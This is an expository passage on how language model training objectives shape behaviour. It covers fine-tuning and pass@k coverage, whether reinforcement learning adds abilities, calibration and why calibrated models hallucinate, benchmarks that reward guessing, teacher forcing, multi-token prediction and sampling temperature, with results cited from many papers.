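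The results for best-of-N do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that best-of-N always draws from the base model, while reinforcement learning draws from a model that keeps changing, so good coverage at the start may not last.

### Confidence and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning with log loss can damage coverage too. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Llama-3-8B to answer 12,000 mathematics problems without showing any reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

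| Passes through the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training made a single answer more likely to be right, but it made a user who could check hundreds of answers less likely to find a right one. The model had become very confident in its top answers, most of which were wrong, so repeated attempts mostly produced the same mistakes. Chen, Raventós and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two problems. A model that is certain of the right answer to the first and of a wrong answer to the second scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that gives each right answer a probability of 0.1 scores only 10% with one attempt, but it passes 50% at seven attempts and approaches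 100% with more.

Late in the first pass through the training data, further training on the easiest problems was lowering performance when the model had many attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose an alternative loss, the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of N attempts is right. Once that chance is close to 1, the problem has almost no further effect on training, so there is little pressure on the model to become certain. This loss improved results with many attempts, including in searches for formal proofs.

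The experiment is a stronger warning about fine-tuning than about pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once.

### Base models that are harder to improve

Later training changes a model's parameters, so its results can depend on properties that the model's predictions don't reveal. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text whose entropy they could calculate. They trained networks to fill in hidden words until the loss was almost at its minimum. With further training, the networks still improved at other tasks, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. The better networks lay in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. Real language models are far from their minimum loss, so this was mainly evidence that models can make equally good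 predictions while some have representations that are more useful for other tasks.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where more pretraining made the final model worse. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed roughly as well as a version trained on half as much text.

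Their explanation is that longer training makes the parameters more fragile. When they added the same amount of random noise to small models, perplexity rose more in those trained on more text. Fine-tuning also disturbs the parameters, and at some point the extra damage exceeds what the extra pretraining gained. They didn't find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model got worse after about 2,500, so the larger one may not have trained long enough to show it.

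Part of the damage seems to come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. The researchers trace this fragility to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. If they are right, the harm from overtraining comes from how developers train rather than from the extra text itself.

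*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* provides a more direct comparison. It pretrained models with different strengths of weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, and then fine-tuned each one on six sets of reasoning problems. A common default strength is 0.1.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Decay with the lowest pretraining loss | Decay with the best fine-tuned model |
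|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A developer who chose the setting by pretraining loss would have picked a worse starting point for later training with four of the five models. The exception was the largest model, and all five were much smaller than leading commercial models.

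Pretraining loss predicts the results of later training better when models differ mainly in size and length of pretraining, as is also true for benchmark scores. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final accuracy well. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text also improved faster and ended up better the longer they had been pretrained.

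*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that loss on held-out examples and pass@k with many attempts are better than scores after fine-tuning at predicting how reinforcement learning will turn out from a given starting point. Pass@k with many attempts is a practical substitute for coverage.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces, it might just make existing abilities reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods in use at the time. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or problems with pictures. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens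 or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions, which minimises log loss as pretraining does, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same reinforcement learning pattern in Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

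Other experiments found that reinforcement learning improved results even when models had many attempts. In a controlled setting, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that it raised pass@128 if pretraining had covered the task only thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers heavily. *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed a trillion-parameter model, whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. For models that use tools over several steps, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained model's advantage over the base model grew with the number of attempts.

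The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. A softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so in a literal sense the base model already has all of them. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so a test with 1,024 attempts would almost certainly miss it. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, the model finds the solution 12% of the time. Reinforcement learning would have made a practically unreachable solution common without adding any new step. This fits the result for tool-using models, where training mostly shifted probability towards strategies that the base model already used.

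Shen and colleagues could examine this more closely in chess, because an engine can evaluate every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely under the fine-tuned model. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the two effects roughly cancelled, so pass@16 barely changed for the larger models even though pass@1 rose substantially. Developers who could check many answers would often have gained more by using the same compute for further pretraining.

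## Calibration and false statements

Log loss rewards a model for matching how often people write something, whether or not it is true. Suppose that in the training text "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" nine times out of ten and with "Sydney" once. The average loss is lowest, at 0.47 bits, when the model gives the two cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that gave Canberra 0.999 and Sydney 0.001 would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 1.00 bits.

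Knowing the truth still helps with prediction, because most writers try to get their facts right, and a model can use the context to tell an encyclopedia from a careless forum post. But log loss does not distinguish true claims from common ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work on models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models sometimes relied on whether the second sentence's claim appeared in their training data instead of on what the first sentence said.

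A model that predicts well can generate false statements even if every sentence in its training corpus is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor must assign probability to them. But if a model generates one with a name, a restaurant and a day that merely sound likely, the sentence is almost certainly false.

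### Three kinds of calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. This is a weak requirement, because someone who forecasts the annual average chance of rain every day meets it without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. For language models, it also matters which events the probabilities refer to.

| What the probability is about | What happens in 70% of the cases given 70% |
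|---|---|
| The next token | That token comes next in the text |
| The meaning of an answer | The source's answer has that meaning, in whatever words |
| The truth of a claim | The claim is true |

A model can be calibrated in one of these ways and not in another. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are naturally calibrated about the next token but mostly produce gibberish. The model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 is calibrated about tokens and meanings, since nine in ten writers name Canberra. As probabilities that each answer is true, however, 0.9 is too low for Canberra and 0.1 is too high for Sydney.

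### When many wordings are right

Many programs use the probability of a model's output as a measure of confidence, but this works badly when several wordings are right, because they share the probability. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen", which means both "I will begin" and "I will start". If translators choose each version half the time, log loss is lowest when the model gives "begin" and "start" 0.5 each, although neither is a mistake. A passage with ten such choices has 1,024 equally good wordings, each with a probability of about 0.001. A low probability can therefore mean either that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or only that there are many right wordings.

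Dinh and Niehues added a second output layer to existing models. It gives each token its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores need not add up to one. In training, the token that occurred counts as right and ten others count as wrong, but those ten never include tokens that the original model rated as strong alternatives. In 15 comparisons where models scored their own translations, the correlation with translation quality was 0.13 to 0.21 for the ordinary probabilities and 0.38 to 0.67 for the new scores. Another automatic system rated the translations' quality, so the exact figures depend on its ratings.

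Another solution is to sample many answers and group them by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) treats "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as one answer. If 35 of 50 sampled answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%, however those answers are worded.

### Why a low loss tends to bring calibration

Log loss is strictly proper, so the true probabilities minimise its expected value, and those probabilities are calibrated. No real model reaches them, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration.

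A model that assigns probabilities to a yes-or-no event is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on the stated probability, such as replacing every 70% with 60%, would lower its expected log loss. If the event happens in 70% of the cases where the model assigns 70%, changing that forecast for the whole group can only raise the loss. If it happens in 60% of them, changing the forecast to 60% lowers the loss by the KL divergence between the two, which is 0.033 bits per case. A perfectly calibrated model may still be far from the true probabilities, because the group may mix cases where the event is certain with cases where it is impossible.

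Neural networks cannot make every conceivable adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version that allows only smooth ones. When the loss is squared error, the square of the calibration error is at most the amount by which the best smooth adjustment would lower the loss. For example, if no smooth adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss, with a slightly different measure of calibration error.

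Extending this to real networks is an informal step. A few extra layers could make a smooth adjustment, so training a large network for long enough should already have produced any easy improvement of this kind. Simpler models may be unable to make such adjustments. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which the single input x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 when the answer is no, and between −1 and 3 when it is yes. Between −1 and 1, the correct probability of yes is 50%. Logistic regression, which can only fit a single S-shaped curve, gives about 79% at x = 0.9, even when fitted to minimise log loss.

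The argument also requires measuring the improvement on new data, so it fails for earlier image classifiers, which overfitted small datasets. It is more plausible for large language models, whose training loss is close to their loss on new text.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to the meanings of answers. If a meaning shared by 70% of a model's answers to a question is right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making every phrasing of that meaning less likely. But the model writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can compute how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. The theory therefore predicts calibration where that distribution is easy for the model to compute in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is possible, but they have only partial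 proofs that training finds these improvements.

### What the measurements show

The best-known early evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly worse after post-training.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral, with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, covering trivia, hard factual questions and two levels of mathematics. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated about meaning. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, since a less accurate model can still be calibrated if it is less confident.

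Models were often overconfident after post-training. A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model suggests that the problem arises during preference training. The base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss on example answers were fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in a third version, which was further trained on preferences between pairs of answers with a loss that is not a proper score.

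Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common final answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of samples gave that answer. This fits the theory, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence directly, but this training may not carry over to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training questions, the stated confidence followed the models' accuracy. In other subjects, it followed their consistency, meaning how strongly their answers concentrated on one option. In those subjects, a model that always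 makes the same mistake would report high confidence in it.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods produced by a language model. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model has to produce some, even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts.

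Suppose a model's training corpus contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, all true, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus does not contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is almost equivalent to the removed one, so about 20% of new statements will concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

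For people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. Any date it generates for them is then wrong 364 times out of 365. So if users ask about people in the same proportions as the source mentions them, about 19.9% of the model's answers are false. The people whose birthdays appear once need not cause errors, since a large model may remember them, but we can use their number to estimate how many others are missing.

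A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but log loss discourages this when the source states a date. If the model gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.99 and divided the rest equally among the dates, its loss on each true date would be 15.2 bits instead of 8.5. Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus does not solve the problem, because the model learns to produce them as often as the source does, and the source's author usually knows the date.

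Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the result by comparing generation with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the source and are valid, and the other half are errors chosen at random. A language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem, for any model, is

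generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the source give to the statements above the threshold.

The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. An error that the model wrongly accepts has a probability of more than 1/|E| when the model generates text, but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects make up some share b of the source's text and add b/2 to the classification error rate. A calibrated model also puts a total probability of b on statements at or below the threshold of 1/|E|. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of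 this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so false statements account for at least b − |V|/|E|.

The same calculation applies to the answers about each person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The model assigns a probability of 1/365 to every date for an unseen person, which is below 1/364, so it rejects the true dates. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the classification error rate is 10%, which doubles to 20%. After corrections, including one for sampling error, the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is 18%. With one million statements, it would be about 8%.

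Log loss keeps δ small for the reason Błasiok and colleagues identified. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling the total to one, changes the loss at a rate whose magnitude is exactly δ. This rate is zero at a minimum of the loss, so δ is zero there too. A model that always answers "I don't know" about unseen people makes no errors, but its δ is about 0.2.

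### Assumptions and objections

The result gives a lower bound on one kind of error under simplified conditions. Real corpora contain falsehoods, which a model can also learn to repeat. Models may also lack a suitable way to represent the problem. For example, they miscount the letters in a word partly because they receive tokens instead of letters.

The theory does not predict errors about facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, or facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala noted that most publications are mentioned repeatedly, so invented references are not statistically inevitable, although early chatbots were notorious for them. Губайловский reports in the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers have since found that the newest models almost never invent references. This agrees with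 the theory, but letting models search the web would produce the same improvement.

A more basic objection is that the framework has no independent notion of truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala count a statement as a fact if the source could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. The original proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the corpus. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for claims that a model could check against other knowledge.

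Das and Srivastava also asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. Under the same assumptions, it cannot if it says anything that was not in its training data. If at most K statements are true and |U| are unseen, each unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, so on average at least 1 − K/|U| of the model's new statements are false. A model that answered "1 January" for every unseen person would be badly calibrated and wrong just as often. Miscalibration helps only if it moves probability to admissions of ignorance or to facts the model has learned.

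Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on film records and found that the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%. Repeating some training examples, in some cases only 5% of them, made models less calibrated and cut hallucination by up to 40%. In the language models they fine-tuned on short biographies, the repetition did not reduce accuracy. The reduction in hallucination was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

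Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the reading, suggested by their paper's title, that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues write that it is inevitable "only for base models". A program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can move a language model toward this behavior, but doing so makes the model less calibrated to the source.

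### Tests that reward guessing

If post-training can remove these errors, their persistence needs another explanation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks in the 2025 paper, nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

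The proposed remedy is to deduct L points for each wrong answer and to state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a model that is right with probability p scores an average of p − (1 − p)L points by answering and zero by abstaining, so it should answer only if p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

The test used 4,326 factual questions and four models that were leading at the time. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, as a simple way to reduce errors. The table shows average scores per question.

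| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With the check, every model was less accurate but scored higher under the penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They were strongly overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for a mistake.

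The experiment shows that accuracy tests penalise a method that reduces errors. It provides weaker evidence that such tests are the main reason the errors persist, because it did not examine how developers decide what to adopt. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even though accuracy remained the usual measure. Users also rarely state how harmful a wrong answer would be, so a model that abstains well when the penalty for errors is stated may still have to determine when to abstain in ordinary use.

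## From predicting tokens to producing whole texts

Pretraining scores a model on one token at a time, always given earlier text that somebody else wrote. When the model writes an essay or a program, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Some critics conclude that errors must build up until long outputs fail. A separate criticism is that predicting from the true text during training can stop a model from learning to plan at all.

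### Teacher forcing and compounding errors

Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each token from the true preceding text rather than from its own output. The model therefore gets little training in continuing after its own mistakes, a weakness researchers call exposure bias. Web text contains errors and corrections, but few of the errors are the model's own.

The best-known argument about compounding errors is a short calculation associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state it precisely. Suppose a question has one right answer of n tokens, and the model has a probability e of getting each token wrong when everything before it is right. The chance of a fully correct answer is

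(1 − e)^n.

With e at 1%, this is 13% for 200 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are strong. Most requests have many acceptable answers, so e should count only tokens that ruin the text. The formula also assumes that mistakes are never repaired. If the model, or a program that checks its work, repairs nine mistakes in ten, e falls from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of a correct 200-token answer rises from 13% to 82%. Errors are also not spread evenly over questions. If the model gets 10% of tokens wrong on a tenth of the questions and none on the others, the average is still 1%, but at least 90% of answers are right.

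An older result comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, such as a driver. A language model does the same with a writer, and its actions are tokens. Suppose a task has H steps worth up to one point each, and the program departs from the expert's path with probability e at each step. A mistake at the first step can cost all H points, one at the second step H − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

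e · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = eH(H + 1)/2.

If a program has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and one point is at stake per step, the quadratic bound means it loses at most 5 points out of 100, but up to 500 out of 1,000. A program that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose only 0.1 points out of 100 and 1 point out of 1,000. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that losses can grow quadratically when recovery is impossible.

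### When length does not matter

Both calculations treat e as fixed, although it depends on training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed what happens when a program learns from the expert by minimising log loss. This is maximum likelihood for whole sequences, so with enough data the learned distribution over whole sequences approaches the expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most

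8R · ln(2M/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, M is the number of candidate models, and R is the highest possible score for a whole sequence. The length H does not appear in the bound. If each text counts as either right or wrong, R is 1. With a million candidate models and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is then at most 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

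The proof depends on the first point where the program and the expert differ. Until then they have followed the same path, so the chance that they ever differ is the same along the expert's path as along the program's. Teacher forcing can therefore measure this chance without running the program on its own output. If the chance stays the same for longer sequences, the error rate per step must be lower, which contradicts the assumption of a fixed e.

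For experts who vary their actions, as human writers do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as data increases, but it still does not depend on length if R is fixed. The result requires that one of the candidate models match the expert exactly and that the number of candidates not grow with length. The second condition is plausible for Transformers because they use the same parameters at every position.

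Foster and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as the length rose from 50 to 500 steps. It did get worse with length when a small Transformer had to close brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex expert, and a rough measure based on the size of the weights supports this explanation. Squared error worked about as well as log loss in the two tasks where they compared them, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the logarithm is necessary.

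Real language models cannot represent the true distribution of text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that dependence on text length can then return. Suppose model A is perfect on 99% of 1,000-token texts but has an extra loss of 1 nat per token on the rest, which averages 10 nats per text across all texts. Model B has an extra loss of 0.009 nats on every token, or 9 nats per text. Log loss favours B, although A's texts are nearly always indistinguishable from real ones and B's small errors accumulate in every text.

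The squared distance between the chosen model's distribution over whole texts and the true one can be about H times as large as the best available model's, even when none of the available models gives extremely low probabilities. If the models can give real text a probability of zero, this ratio has no upper limit. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that any objective that adds up separate token losses can lead to a ratio of about H, so replacing the logarithm with another token-level score would not remove the dependence on length. A method that compares whole sequences avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. The proofs use constructed examples, and nobody has shown how close real language models come to them.

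### When the model never learns the decisive step

The compounding argument assumes the model has learned to predict the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task where this assumption fails. In a path-star graph, several separate paths lead out from a central starting point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later point has a single way onward. The path is easy to find by working backwards, since only one path leads from the goal to the start.

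Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct first step when it predicts the second, so it can find each later point by looking up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model learns the shortcut, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to work out the whole path. It has to learn the first step from the first step's token alone, which is much harder.

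They trained several networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the share of paths that GPT-2 Large got entirely right. In the "hidden answer" version, meaningless tokens replaced the true answer in the model's input, so the model could not use the shortcut.

| Paths from the start | Points per path | Teacher forcing | Hidden answer | Answer written backwards |
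|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With teacher forcing, the model did no better than choosing a path at random. A small Transformer given the correct first step completed even paths of 40 points almost perfectly, so errors were not building up along the way. Given a random first step instead, models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it was the wrong one.

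By the chain rule, a perfect next-token predictor would solve this task. That predictor also has the lowest possible log loss, so the failure occurs because training does not find it. The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same problem.

In a follow-up, *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with many right answers, which they compare to inventing puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the setup. In one task, the model had to name two children and then their shared parent in a network it had learned from examples. With teacher forcing, the parent is easy to predict once both children are visible, so training does little to make the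 model choose the parent in advance. Instead, the model has to learn pair by pair which children go together. If each parent has 100 children, that takes about 100 times as many examples as learning each child's parent.

The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Adding the hidden-answer objective raised this share nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks for a 2-billion-parameter model, and reduced copying from the training data. Teacher forcing was inefficient on these tasks but did not fail completely, and more data should narrow the gap. On real news summaries, the gain in variety was small and did not appear in smaller models.

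### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction makes the shortcut harder to use without giving up log loss. In the version that Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, tested, one network feeds k output layers. At each position t, the first predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on. The loss is the sum of their log losses:

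L = −Σ_t [log q_1(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t) + … + log q_k(x_{t+k} | x_1, …, x_t)].

At the start of a path, the second output layer has to predict the second step without seeing the first. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to predict just two tokens at a time raised accuracy on path-star graphs with two paths from 50% to 100%, even though the model still wrote one token at a time. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% with seven-token prediction. On arithmetic puzzles, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

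Gains on real text are smaller and less consistent. Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of code. Predicting four tokens instead of one raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8% on one programming benchmark and from 22.8% to 24.0% on another, but lowered it from 2.8% to 1.6% on a harder one. Small models did worse when trained to predict several tokens. On multiple-choice questions in ordinary language, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four lowered scores slightly.

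Many recent models use multi-token prediction, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 (Teoh, 2026, *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*). The loss on the extra tokens usually has a small weight. In a test reported in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), predicting one extra token, with a loss weight of 0.1, improved benchmark scores and increased training time by 7%. The next-token loss on held-out text was nearly identical with and without the extra token, so the improvement would not have shown up in that loss.

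Multi-token prediction can also speed up generation. The extra output layers predict several tokens ahead, and the main model then checks all these predictions at once and keeps those consistent with its own. In DeepSeek-V3, the prediction for the second token is kept 85% to 90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Teoh notes that the speedup is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where generating text is often the slowest part.

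Teoh also found a flaw in the usual loss. For an extra output layer, the gradient at the logits is again the predicted probability minus the target, p − x. It splits into two parts:

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x),

where q is the model's own next-token forecast for the same position, made after seeing the tokens in between. The first part moves the early guess towards this better-informed forecast. The second part is mostly noise, because it depends on which token happened to occur. Keeping only the first part in the gradient for the extra layers and the shared network improved next-token perplexity, speed and accuracy at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

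### Why developers change the probabilities before sampling

Because log loss penalizes a model most heavily for giving too little probability to a token that occurs, a trained model spreads a little probability over many unlikely tokens. This does little harm to a single prediction, but generating a long text requires sampling from these probabilities hundreds of times, and one bad token can spoil the result.

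Developers can reduce the problem by lowering the temperature, T. The program divides every logit by T before the softmax, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the total to one. A T below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens, and as T approaches zero the program always picks the most likely one. Developers can also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%.

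Suppose that at every position there are two good tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.38, and 20 bad ones with 0.001 each.

| Sampling method | Two good tokens | All bad tokens | Chance of no bad token in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% and 38% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 71% and 29% | 0.004% | 99% |
| Two likeliest tokens only | 61% and 39% | 0% | 100% |

Truncation can make the log loss on real text infinite, so it makes sense only when the aim is to produce one good text rather than predict everything people write. Both methods also reduce variety, which can hurt when a user draws many answers and keeps the best. Neither corrects a model whose most likely token is wrong, so they would not help with the first step of a path-star graph.

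Nagarajan and colleagues tried adding the randomness earlier, by putting a meaningless random string before each training example and a new one before each output. The model then gave varied answers even when the program always chose the most likely token, and in their tasks this worked about as well as ordinary sampling or better. They don't know why it works, and the method requires special training.

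### What long agent runs show

Agents are models that work through tasks in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task would take a skilled person at the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version METR (2026) released in January take people eight hours or more.

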